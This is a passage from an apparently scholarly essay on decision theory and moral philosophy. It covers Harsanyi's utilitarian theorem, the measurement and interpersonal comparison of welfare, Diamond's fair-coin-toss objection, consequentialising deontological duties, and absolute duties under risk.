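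Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this link important even if the theorem does not establish utilitarianism. Broome explains the link in *General and Personal Good* (2015). The link leaves prioritarians with two options. They can say that caution about welfare is good for each person, and keep ex ante Pareto. Or they can judge each person's prospects by expected welfare and reject ex ante Pareto, like the prioritarians in the previous section who refused a gamble that was better for the only person it affected.

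### Bernoulli's Hypothesis

Utilitarians could complete Harsanyi's argument by showing that people should be risk-neutral about their welfare. This is Bernoulli's Hypothesis, on which one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high.

If the hypothesis is true, the expected values of w and u represent the same ranking of lotteries. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, w and u then differ only by a positive affine transformation, so u = a·w + b for some positive a. Suppose u = 2w + 3. The welfare levels (5, 5) give utilities of 13 and 13, and (10, 0) gives 23 and 3. Total utility is 26 in both outcomes and total welfare is 10 in both, so adding utilities ranks the outcomes as equally good, as a utilitarian would. For a fixed group of people with the same utility function, a and b never affect which sum is larger.

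Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention an alternative principle that would serve the same purpose, on which equal gains and losses of welfare cancel out in a coin toss. Replacing a toss between 8 and 2 with one between 6 and 4 lowers the better result by 2 and raises the worse result by 2, so the principle implies that the two tosses are equally good. But if utility is √w, the toss between 6 and 4 is better.

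As Broome's example of the hours of philosophy showed, the hypothesis implies that an even bet at double-or-quits is as good as keeping what one has. At slightly better odds, the bet would be better. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 50 and can make ten bets in a row, each with a 51% chance of doubling her welfare and a 49% chance of reducing it to 0. She has about a 0.12% chance of ending with 51,200 and otherwise ends with 0. Her expected welfare is about 61, so the hypothesis implies that she is better off making the bets than keeping her 50, though few people would recommend this to a friend.

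Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Suppose that Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare, while Bob's utility equals his welfare. Impartiality requires (4, 0) to be as good as (0, 4), so Ann's weight must be twice Bob's. But it also requires (9, 0) to be as good as (0, 9), so her weight must be three times his. No weights satisfy both requirements. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality therefore imply that the same attitude to risk in welfare is correct for everybody. Neutrality seems the natural choice for this shared attitude because of its symmetry. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has suggested a similar argument.

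The argument gives neutrality some advantage over any particular degree of caution. But someone can be confident that caution is right without knowing how much caution is right, just as we can be confident that a punishment should fit the crime without knowing the correct sentence. Anyone who thinks that Ann may reasonably be more cautious than Bob about her own life, and that her prospects should be judged accordingly, also has a reason to doubt the premises.

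A different approach starts with an observer who already ranks outcomes by a utilitarian sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and respecting the Pareto principle, and they prove that the functions in the sum must then be VNM utilities. Mongin (1994) had earlier argued that at least one of Sen's major objections has an answer.

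In the square-root case, the utilitarian observer ranks (5, 5) and (10, 0) equally, but a sum of square roots favours (5, 5). So if people's utilities are square roots of their welfare, no extension of the observer's ranking can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle. Utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises must therefore also accept Bernoulli's Hypothesis. But a prioritarian can start from a sum of square roots and conclude, by the same reasoning, that caution is good for each person. Fleurbaey and Mongin's result shows which views are consistent with each other, but a prioritarian will not accept its assumption that a utilitarian ranking can respect the Pareto principle.

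### A dispute about words?

Ann's ten bets might bring her a welfare of 51,200, but what would make it true that her life had 51,200 units rather than 5,000? In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008), Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another.

Broome suggests using Bernoulli's Hypothesis as a definition. Suppose that an apple is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between a banana and a coconut. We can then define the difference in goodness between the banana and the apple as equal to the difference between the apple and the coconut. Broome compares this to a balance in which a banana and a coconut in one pan weigh as much as two identical apples in the other.

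On this definition, Ann's bets are no longer a counterexample. If a certain 50 is better for her than a 0.12% chance of the best life, we were wrong to assign that life a welfare of 51,200. The correct number must be below about 42,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared measuring utility to measuring temperature. People could once say only that one thing was warmer than another, until thermometry let them measure the differences.

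Sen thought he could measure welfare on a scale without using gambles. Greaves quotes an imaginary conversation in which a character who speaks for Sen says that his numbers "reflect my views of the welfare levels and gaps", which he knows by introspection and does not derive from anyone's choices. Harsanyi replied that Sen would use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to evaluate every policy while refusing to call them welfare, and described this as a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

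Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's point, but with good reason. In her view, words such as "welfare" had no definite scale before decision theory. She compares the question to whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. The ordinary use of "big" determines which package is bigger, but not which of these meanings is correct.

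The same thing has happened in physics. Newton's followers believed both that an object's mass does not depend on its speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. "Rest mass" does not depend on speed, while "relativistic mass" gives momentum when multiplied by velocity, and modern textbooks choose one of them as the meaning of "mass". Greaves calls the dispute with Sen and Weymark "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that Harsanyi could make a similar choice about "welfare" without contradicting anything that was definitely true before, and could then prove that utilitarianism, so defined, follows from his premises.

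The three lives from the square-root example illustrate her view. Suppose two people agree that the middle life is exactly as good for anybody as a coin toss between the worst life and the best. One calls herself a prioritarian and assigns the lives welfare levels of 0, 2.5 and 10, while the other calls himself a utilitarian and assigns them 0, 1 and 2. If both accept Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, they will agree that two middle lives are as good as one best life and one worst life. If they also agree about all other gambles within a single life, they will agree about every distribution and every lottery, so they seem to disagree only about how to use the word "welfare".

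This defence makes Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarian, but it also makes utilitarianism less controversial. Someone who strongly favours the worst off can count as a utilitarian, provided they are equally cautious about risks within one life. The conclusion still excludes anyone who is more cautious about inequality than about risk. But it does not show, as some utilitarians hoped, that we should give no extra weight to the worst off when welfare is measured on some other scale.

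### Rival scales of welfare

The two people in the example would have something real to disagree about if another method could measure differences in welfare. Greaves knows of three attempts to find a scale without gambles, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe six. The table compares four of those six with the gamble scale. In every row except the one for just-noticeable differences, a neutral state has value 0 and some good state has value 1.

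| Method | How it measures a state x | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | x is worth p if it is as good for someone as a chance p of the good state and otherwise the neutral one | Neutrality about risk |
| Person trade-off | x is worth 1/n if raising n people from neutral to x does as much good as raising one person to the good state | Overall good is the sum of people's welfare |
| Time trade-off | x is worth 1/n if n years in x are as good as one year in the good state | Welfare adds up over time |
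| Just-noticeable differences | x is worth the number of smallest detectable steps of pleasure between no pleasure and x | Hedonism, and that every step is an equal amount of welfare |
| Rankings of exchanges | x is worth 1/2 if exchanging neutral for x is as good as exchanging x for the good state | People can compare exchanges |

Person trade-offs cannot settle the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians, because the values they produce can already include a concern for the worse off. The prioritarian who adds up square roots of welfare believes that the middle life has only a quarter of the best life's welfare. But she also thinks that raising two people from the worst life to the middle one does as much good as raising one person from the worst to the best, so the method gives the middle life a value of 1/2.

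Time trade-offs avoid comparing people, but they add up welfare over time. If each extra year of life benefits someone less than the year before, it will take more years in state x to match one good year, so the method will give x too low a number. A related method measures each kind of good in units of another, such as achievement in units of pleasure. It fails if the two interact, for instance if achievements are worth more to someone who enjoys them.

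In a manuscript of 1782, Bentham considered measuring pleasure by counting its smallest noticeable steps, and the economist Francis Edgeworth developed the idea a century later. The method implies that a person who notices finer differences gains more welfare from the same rise in income. Greaves also sees no reason to expect equal numbers of steps to be equally important. There might be many more steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if we would ordinarily judge the two differences to be equal. The same problem could affect a scale based on hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons. The gamble scale comes from judgements about what is better for people, so it has to bear some relation to how much a change matters. Greaves takes this as a reason to prefer it.

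Rankings of exchanges are a more serious alternative. Franz Alt developed the method in 1936, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the most general of the six because it puts no substantive constraints on comparisons of welfare. Adler favours it. It is not one of the three attempts that Greaves discusses.

Suppose someone judges that going from the worst life to the middle one is a much smaller improvement than going from the middle life to the best. They may also think the middle life is as good as a coin toss between the other two, because they think people should be careful with their welfare. These judgements are consistent, and for this person Bernoulli's Hypothesis is a substantive but false claim about risk.

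If I can decide which of two improvements in welfare is larger only by asking which one I would take a bigger risk for, I am still using the gamble scale. I have a scale that does not depend on gambles if I can compare the improvements by thinking about the lives themselves, as Sen believed he could. Nebel's *Ethics without numbers* develops a framework that replaces numerical utilities with the properties they are supposed to represent, but we can still ask in it whether one gap in welfare is larger than another.

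Adler, like some other prioritarians, rejects ex ante Pareto for uncertain prospects. He therefore does not need a curved utility function to defend priority for the worse off, and he can accept neutrality about a person's own risks.

Weymark (2005) replies to Broome in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He concedes that one proposal, from Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he argues that the proposal gives no compelling normative reason to treat the gamble scale as the right measure of welfare. Another of Broome's proposals relies on a relation of strength of preference, which the expected-utility axioms do not contain. So any good reasons to measure welfare by gambles have to come from outside the axioms.

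### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Even if we settle how to measure welfare within each life, Ann's and Bob's utilities may be on different scales, as the two travellers' were. Their sum then gives a unit of Bob's welfare more or less weight than a unit of Ann's. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that, even with Bernoulli's Hypothesis, Harsanyi's theorem establishes only *weighted* utilitarianism. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, also describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. Impartiality makes the weights equal, but it requires us to know when Ann is as well off as Bob.

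Broome regards comparing welfare between people as a bigger obstacle than measuring one person's welfare. The problem of comparison has led many economists who measure welfare by preferences to give up utilitarianism and keep little more than the Pareto principle.

Earlier economists had often made such comparisons without defending them. Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou argued that each extra pound benefits a person less as they get richer, so moving money from rich to poor increases total welfare. As Broome points out, this conclusion depends on comparing people, because it assumes that money affects everyone's welfare in the same way. Edgeworth thought that some people benefit more from wealth than others, in which case the largest total might require giving those people more.

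Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem. Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem assumes that we can compare people's welfare. In a passage that Nebel quotes in a forum comment, Broome says that one benefit "counts for more" than another if it is better to bring about the first. On this view, someone who ranks every outcome has already compared benefits to Ann with benefits to Bob. Ethical judgements therefore help to determine the units in which we measure people's good.

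Richard Jeffrey claimed in 1971 that interpersonal comparisons instead follow from Harsanyi's work. We start with each person's own preferences and a social ranking we judge fair, and work out the comparisons from them. For example, if a fair ranking treats an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob as equally good additions, we can conclude that Ann and Bob gain equally.

In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel rejects both views and argues that Harsanyi's theorem neither presupposes such comparisons nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, saying that adding different people's goods directly would be like adding lengths and masses, but that the theorem adds *moral* utilities, which measure how much each person's situation contributes to overall value. Similarly, decathlon officials add points for a long jump to points for a sprint without supposing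 that some number of metres is the same amount of anything as some number of seconds.

The example of the parent who counts their own child's welfare ten times over supports Nebel's view. Such a parent need not believe that their child gets ten times as much welfare from a toy as another child would, so we cannot use their ranking to tell who benefits more. Jeffrey can reply that the parent's ranking is unfair, but we cannot judge that without already having some idea of how much each child gains.

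Harsanyi said that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* they compared people's welfare, even without enough facts to do so objectively, just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses. The analogy works for weighted sums. But if there are no facts about whether Ann is as well off as Bob, the principle of impartiality in the previous section does not apply to them, and we have no basis for saying that weights of 1 and 1 are fairer than weights of 999 and 1.

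According to Karni and Weymark (2024), one response to the problem is that a social observer's choices reveal comparisons between people. They cite Binmore as an advocate. This response has the same difficulty as Jeffrey's, because a biased observer's choices also reveal weights.

Harsanyi compared people's utilities by *imaginative empathy*. To compare the utility he got from a new car with the utility a friend got from a new sailboat, he asked how he would feel about the boat if he had taken up sailing too. In his chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, the economist Robert Sugden grants that Harsanyi might imagine his friend's enjoyment accurately. But Harsanyi must then compare it with his own enjoyment of the car, and another equally well-informed judge might have the opposite preference. Harsanyi needs all such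 judges to agree. Sugden thinks we have no reason to expect this unless people already share a measure of welfare, and nobody has found one.

Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, adds that a person may have attributes that the judge could not possibly have. For instance, if having Bob's particular parents is essential to being Bob, Ann may be unable to imagine truly being him. None of this proves that comparisons are impossible. A prisoner under torture is surely worse off than a healthy person on holiday. But utilitarians need a way to compare much closer cases, and expected utility theory does not provide one.

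An expected-utility maximiser can therefore reject ex ante Pareto, as the egalitarian does, or impartiality, as the parent does. If they accept both, they can still deny Bernoulli's Hypothesis and prefer (5, 5) to (10, 0). If they accept the hypothesis, they can deny that different people's welfare is comparable, so there is no total to maximise. And if they agree that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, they can still deny that bringing it about is always right.

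## Fairness, rights and duties as parts of an outcome

Many people care how a result comes about as well as what it is. They think that a hospital should choose fairly between two patients who need the same kidney, or that it is wrong to kill one person even to stop five other killings. Expected utility theory judges an option only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, but it does not specify what an outcome contains. We can therefore include much of what matters morally in the outcome, including how the result came about.

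### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi's premise that the overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a single donated kidney. Two patients, whom we can call Ann and Bob, need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can give it to Ann outright or toss a fair coin:

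| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| No toss | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Many people think it is better to toss a coin for the kidney, even though it doesn't matter which patient gets it, because the toss gives the loser a chance.

An agent who satisfies the axioms cannot have this preference. Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and B the outcome in which Bob does. If both have a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 1.

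We can reach the same result without numbers. Let F be the toss, ½A + ½B, and suppose that F ≻ A and F ≻ B. By independence, we can mix an equal chance of F into both sides of F ≻ A, which gives F ≻ ½A + ½F. We can also mix an equal chance of A into both sides of F ≻ B, which gives ½A + ½F ≻ ½A + ½B = F. By transitivity, F is better than itself, which is impossible.

Dropping independence may not be enough to allow a preference for the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this preference also conflicts with *State Dominance*, the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the world turns out. On heads the two options have the same outcome, and on tails their outcomes are equally good, so State Dominance implies that the options are equally good. Rank-dependent utility theory, a leading rival to expected utility theory, rejects independence but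 keeps State Dominance.

Another way to defend the toss is to drop expected utility theory for Ann and Bob instead of for the hospital. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of them and a one-half chance of a kidney is worth 0.6, the toss is worth 1.2 in total and giving the kidney to Ann is worth only 1. But according to rank-dependent theory, a cautious patient values the half chance less than half as much as a kidney. If it is worth 0.4, the toss is worth only 0.8, and the hospital needs another reason to prefer it, such as a dislike of unequal prospects. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rank-dependent theories can justify the toss only with rather specific, ad hoc assumptions. They favour a theory in which chances are among the things people care about.

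### Counting the fair chance as part of the outcome

The most common reply to Diamond keeps all the axioms and changes the description of the outcomes. If Ann wins the toss, the outcome is that she gets the kidney by a fair procedure. We can label this A′ and the matching outcome for Bob B′. If A′ and B′ each have a utility of 1.2 and A has a utility of 1, the toss is better than A by 0.2. Preferring the toss does not violate independence, because the toss no longer mixes A with B.

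This seems reasonable, since we already distinguish getting money honestly from getting it by theft. The danger is that we could excuse any preference in the same way. Suppose a lottery gives Ann a probability p of getting the kidney and Bob the rest, and let V(p) be how good the hospital thinks the lottery is. We can write the probability into the outcome, so that "Ann gets the kidney after having a chance of p" and "Bob gets it after Ann had a chance of p" both have utility V(p). The expected utility of the lottery is then

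p·V(p) + (1 − p)·V(p) = V(p)

A hospital that values fairness might have V(p) = 1 + 0.8p(1 − p), which is 1.2 for a fair coin and 1 for an outright gift. But the equation holds whatever V is, even for a hospital that thought, for no reason, that Ann's ideal chance was exactly 37%. If every difference in description can count, we learn almost nothing about an agent from knowing that it satisfies the axioms.

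Broome (1991), in *Rationality and the sure-thing principle*, restricts redescription by letting us treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. A hospital that uses a fair toss can therefore redescribe its outcomes, because Bob has a complaint if the hospital simply picks Ann but no such complaint if he loses the toss. The 37% hospital cannot do the same unless somebody can say what is good about that number.

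The rule also applies to Allais's tickets. Someone who turns down a certain $2,400, gambles and wins nothing may feel worse than someone who wins nothing but had no certain prize to turn down. If it is rational to mind this, the two outcomes are different, and the usual pair of choices no longer violates independence. To apply the rule, we therefore have to decide which preferences are reasonable, and we cannot do that from the axioms alone. If no preference between outcomes is irrational in itself, the rule permits every redescription.

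A second problem concerns the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is about an agent who can rank *all* lotteries over the outcomes. If A′ is an outcome, one of those lotteries yields A′ for certain. But if Ann was certain to get the kidney, she did not get it by a fair toss, so nobody could offer this lottery. The fruit scale relied on swapping sure things like this for gambles. As *VNM expected utility theory* points out, the proof assumes that the agent does not care about the source of the probabilities. An alternative theory, which Ethan Bolker published in 1967, avoids this assumption but determines the utilities less precisely.

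The same post discusses a parent who doesn't mind whether her son or her daughter gets a free car, but would rather decide by a coin toss. It suggests that she can keep the original outcomes if she treats fairness only as a tie-breaker and would not sacrifice any chance of a car for it. We can test this by offering her a toss with a 2% chance that neither child gets the car. If the fair outcomes are worth 1.2 and an outright gift is worth 1, she should accept, since the toss is worth 0.98 × 1.2, or about 1.18. If she only wants to break a tie, she should refuse.

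An agent can sometimes be fair without using chance. In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Goetz imagines having one balloon a day to give to Betty or Veronica, who live in a nursing home and never remember who got the last one. Veronica likes balloons slightly more. If we look at each day separately, giving her the balloon with a probability of 0.8 is worse than giving it to her for certain, so she gets it every day. A commenter replied that the agent's utility function can apply to whole histories. Suppose the utility of ten days is 1.2√v + √b, where v and b are the numbers of balloons that Veronica and Betty receive. The best plan then gives Veronica six balloons and Betty four, and the agent can schedule them in advance. Diamond's case is harder because the hospital has only one kidney to give, so the patients can't take turns.

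### What Hammond meant by "consequentialism"

The parent's preference for tossing a coin causes trouble if she has to make more than one choice. If her daughter wins the toss, her son can point out that the parent prefers a toss to giving his sister the car outright, and ask for another. If the parent considers only who might get the car from now on, she is in the same position as before the first toss, so she should toss again after every result. The economist Mark Machina made an example of this kind famous in 1989. The parent can avoid repeated tosses by taking the past into account, because giving her daughter the car now would honour the result of a fair toss, which another toss would ignore.

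Peter Hammond, another economist, used sequences of choices like this to argue *for* expected utility theory in 1988. He represented them as decision trees, which show in order an agent's choices and the chance events between them. His main principle was that the results of an agent's choices should depend only on the available consequences and their probabilities, not on how the tree arranges them. He also assumed that an agent who reaches a later point in a tree should choose as if a new tree began there. From these requirements he derived an ordering of lotteries and the independence axiom, and by adding a continuity assumption he obtained expected utility theory.

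Hammond called his principle "consequentialism", but it differs from the moral doctrine of that name because it does not mention rightness or goodness. He also allowed a consequence to include anything relevant to the choice, so the parent can satisfy the principle if "after a fair toss" is part of the consequence. Somebody who never lies can also satisfy it, if "I told a lie" is part of the consequence, and so can a sadist. Conversely, a person may believe that only good outcomes make acts right but compare gambles by their worst possible result. This person accepts the moral doctrine but violates independence, so they cannot satisfy Hammond's requirements. His theorem therefore does not support the moral doctrine.

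### Turning a duty into a ranking

Diamond's critics counted the fairness of the coin toss as part of the outcome, and some philosophers extend this approach to whole moral theories. To *consequentialise* a theory is to restate it as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts on acts.

Consider a duty not to kill one person, even to prevent five other people from each committing a killing. Simply adding killings to the list of bad things does not reproduce this duty, because five killings are worse than one. But the ranking can differ from agent to agent. For an agent i and an outcome x, let kᵢ(x) be the number of killings that i commits and mᵢ(x) the number that everybody else commits. Then let

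uᵢ(x) = −100·kᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x)

| | You kill one person | You refrain, and five others kill |
|---|---|---|
| Killings by you | 1 | 0 |
| Killings by others | 0 | 5 |
| Utility for you | −100 | −5 |
| Utility for a bystander | −1 | −5 |

You should refrain, but a bystander who applies the same formula should hope that you don't. Any number above 5 would give the same result as 100. But if the duty is absolute, no finite number is large enough, so we have to compare your own killings first and consider other people's only to break ties.

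The formula has to change again if you would be the killer of the five as well. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) describes a villain who has sent a runaway trolley towards five people and can now stop it only by pushing a bystander to his death. Many people think the villain still must not push him. The formula gives pushing him a utility of −100 and letting the trolley run a utility of −500, so it favours pushing. It matches the intuition only if the extra weight applies just to a killing that the agent commits *now*, which makes the ranking depend on the time as well as the agent.

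The philosopher James Dreier's general recipe is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to do this, by ranking the outcome of every act the theory permits above that of every alternative it forbids. Dreier claims that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Douglas Portmore made nearly the same claim in 2007.

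They draw different conclusions from it. Dreier thinks that a theory and its restatement are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. For Portmore, they are rival theories and the restatement is better. It keeps the intuitive verdicts about killing and promising, and adds an attractive idea from utilitarianism, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. (In later work he speaks of the outcome that the agent has most reason to prefer.)

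Common-sense morality also contains permissions, which are harder to restate. In the encyclopedia's example, someone in moderate pain owns two painkillers and needs both, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think the owner may keep them. One theory allows this by ranking acts in two ways. The first ranking counts only benefits to others, and the second counts everyone's benefits but multiplies the owner's by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative scores higher on both. Keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, and giving them away scores 2 and 2, so both are permissible. But the theory no longer requires the owner to maximise a single quantity.

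### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories cannot be consequentialised. He treats a theory as a rule that says which outcomes an agent may bring about, given the ones available. He then proves that such a rule amounts to maximising exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if it meets three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A theory that fails it |
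|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Any two agents with the same available outcomes may bring about the same ones | Nobody may violate a right, even to prevent more violations by others |
| No moral dilemmas | Some available outcome is always permissible | It is always wrong to violate a right, and sometimes every option violates one |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right when x is available | An outcome is right if it has at least 80% as much welfare as the best one available |

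Dominance is the least intuitive of these. Suppose the available outcomes have total welfare of 120, 100 and 80. Under the 80% rule an outcome needs at least 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Now replace the 120 with 60. The best outcome is now 100, so the threshold falls to 80 and 80 becomes right, although 100 is still available. Maximising on a fixed ranking cannot produce this result. If 100 is better than 80, a maximiser may never choose 80 when 100 is available. If they are equally good, 80 should have been right in the first choice, because 100 was. Brown shows that theories with two rankings can also violate dominance.

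Defenders of consequentialising have an answer for each condition. They can give every agent a separate ranking, as in the formula for killing. Brown replies that this leaves nothing that deserves to be called "the good". To combine the rankings into one list, we would have to compare an outcome as Ann should rank it with an outcome as Bob should rank it. Nobody ever chooses between those, so the theory's verdicts are consistent with many different lists.

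This reply succeeds against people who want to show that dutiful agents share a goal with utilitarians, because utilitarianism requires all agents to have the same aim, and the formula gives you and the bystander opposite aims. A dutiful agent can still maximise expected utility, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives each agent a separate utility function.

Martin Peterson has suggested representing dilemmas with a circular ranking. If A is above B, B is above C and C is above A, each is outranked by an alternative, so all three are wrong. But a circular ranking violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent it. Dreier considers theories with dilemmas implausible. Brown agrees, but thinks this supports his view that consequentialism isn't empty, since it denies something that people can sensibly assert.

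To satisfy dominance, we could redescribe the outcomes again and distinguish "80 when 120 was available" from "80 when 100 was the most available". This is the same kind of redescription as in the hospital example, and it needs the same kind of justification. It may be reasonable to care about how much good one has passed up. But if every outcome's description includes the whole list of alternatives, no choice in one situation can conflict with a choice in another.

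### When we don't know whether an act would break a duty

Brown's conditions concern choices whose outcomes are certain. Under risk, an agent also needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, and a duty often doesn't determine this.

Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) poses the problem with a case that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different routes. Each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You accept an absolute duty not to kill anyone who is innocently causing a threat, but you may kill a deliberate attacker. You can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

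In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three possible policies for acts that might violate a duty. If the duty forbids any act with *some* chance of violating it, it forbids nearly everything, since almost any act might, for example, break a forgotten promise. If the duty applies only when a violation is certain, it will hardly ever apply. The third policy is to forbid acts whose probability of violating the duty exceeds some threshold.

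Suppose you may shoot if there is at least a 0.95 chance that you will wrong no one. For each skier, independently, the chance is 0.96. You may therefore shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that you wrong no one by shooting both is

0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92

which is below the threshold. Each act is permissible, and the two together are not. Moving the threshold does not help, because enough independent risks will always cross it. Huemer applies the argument to criminal courts. If each defendant is guilty with a probability of 0.96 and a court convicts a hundred of them, the chance that it punishes no innocent person is under 2%. Yet without accepting some risk of this kind, a court could never convict anybody.

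Smith and Jackson conclude, as does Huemer, that uncertainty is a fatal problem for absolute duties. Expected utility theory avoids this problem if the duty has a finite weight. Suppose that killing an innocent person is 100 times as bad as failing to prevent a death. A shot with a 4% chance of killing an innocent skier has an expected harm of 4 and saves ten lives, for a net gain of 6. Shooting both skiers has a net gain of 12, so two acceptable shots never add up to an unacceptable pair. But with this weight you must also kill a person you *know* to be innocent if that would save 101 others. Seth Lazar, who thinks duties can give way when enough is at stake, uses a method of this general kind to extend his moral theory to risky choices. An absolutist cannot give the duty a finite weight, and an infinite weight gives every act with any risk of wrongdoing an expected utility of minus infinity.

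Defenders of absolute duties have answered in several ways. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that duties are owed to individuals, not to groups. Each skier has a claim that you not shoot unless you are sure enough about *that skier*. There is no further person, made up of both skiers, who has a claim that 0.92 is too low, so you may shoot both. This fits how most people think about courts. A judge who convicts a hundred defendants, each on good enough evidence, has not failed any of them, even if at least one of them is probably innocent.

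This answer is less satisfying when a single act exposes many people to a small risk. If a factory imposes an independent one-in-a-million chance of death on each of a million people, the chance that it kills at least one of them is about 63%, yet the risk to each person is well below any plausible threshold. Under Aboodi and colleagues' approach, the expected death can still count as a harm to weigh against the factory's benefits, but not as a breach of an absolute duty.

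Tarsney tries to explain where a threshold could come from. He considers someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. If there was a promise, keeping it is better than any pleasure and breaking it is worse than any boredom. Suppose that without a promise painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If the chance of a promise is at least one-half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Painting then *stochastically dominates* the game, and it is hard to see how anybody could justify going to the game. Below one-half, the game is more likely to be worth at least 20, so painting no longer dominates it and this argument doesn't apply.

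The one-half threshold is principled but lax. Tarsney admits that a judge should not feel free to ignore a 49% chance that a defendant is innocent, though he leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds. He deals with the skiers by assessing each choice separately and denying that the pair needs its own assessment. Oddly, this implies that you may shoot both skiers with one bullet if you could also have shot each of them separately, but not if the one bullet was your only option.

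Other absolutists reject the way the problem describes acts. Some say that duties forbid only *intentional* harm to the innocent, and that people know their own intentions. But Huemer reports that Smith and Jackson doubt anyone can be completely certain of their intentions either, and you intend to shoot the skier whether or not the skier turns out to be innocent. A Kantian can say that morality judges the principle a person acts on. According to Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an act then either fulfils a duty or doesn't, and no act has a 0.96 chance of doing so. This removes the probabilities from the assessment of the act, but you still have to decide how much evidence a decent principle about shooting skiers would require.

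### Does the restatement misdescribe the agent's reasons?

It is easy to make one moral theory match another's verdicts, and a Kantian theory can be made to match utilitarianism's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that acts are right if they show proper respect for humanity, and adding that an act shows respect exactly when it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The resulting theory gives the same verdicts as Bentham's, but this is no reason to think Bentham was a Kantian. That some ranking fits a dutiful person's choices is equally poor evidence that the person is a consequentialist.

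Schroeder objects that moral theories also explain why acts are right, and that the restatement replaces that explanation with a different one. A Kantian refuses to kill because of what she owes the victim, not because a killing by her would score −100. Dreier would answer that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of an outcome worth choosing, so the two explanations do not conflict. Schroeder replies with a theory sketched by Robert Nozick, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and can be traded off, while the rule against sacrifice only permits or forbids. It seems natural to say that only happiness makes outcomes good on this theory, and that the rule limits how we may pursue it.

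A single ranking also loses distinctions that a moral theory may need. Schroeder mentions a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many defenders of duties would say this is wrong even though it has a better result than the permissible alternatives. If their theory is restated as a single ranking, the doctor's act can at best rank just below those alternatives, level with giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking correctly classes both acts as wrong, but it does not show that the doctor's act did more good than the permissible alternatives.

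Schroeder also notices that Dreier and Portmore cannot both be right. If a restated theory is just the original in new notation, as Dreier holds, it cannot be more attractive than the original, as Portmore needs it to be. Muñoz raises a different objection to Portmore. He argues that the idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome is compelling only to people who think that acting is nothing more than producing results. But someone who says that killing one person is worse than letting five die, when the only difference in later effects is four fewer deaths, has given up that view of action and so has lost their reason to want a consequentialist theory.

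Portmore replies to the related charge that his agent refuses to kill out of a self-indulgent wish for clean hands. In his view, the agent may rank the outcomes as she does *because* the victim is a person she owes respect. If so, her ranking need not misrepresent what she ultimately cares about, although it still adds a step between the victim and the refusal.

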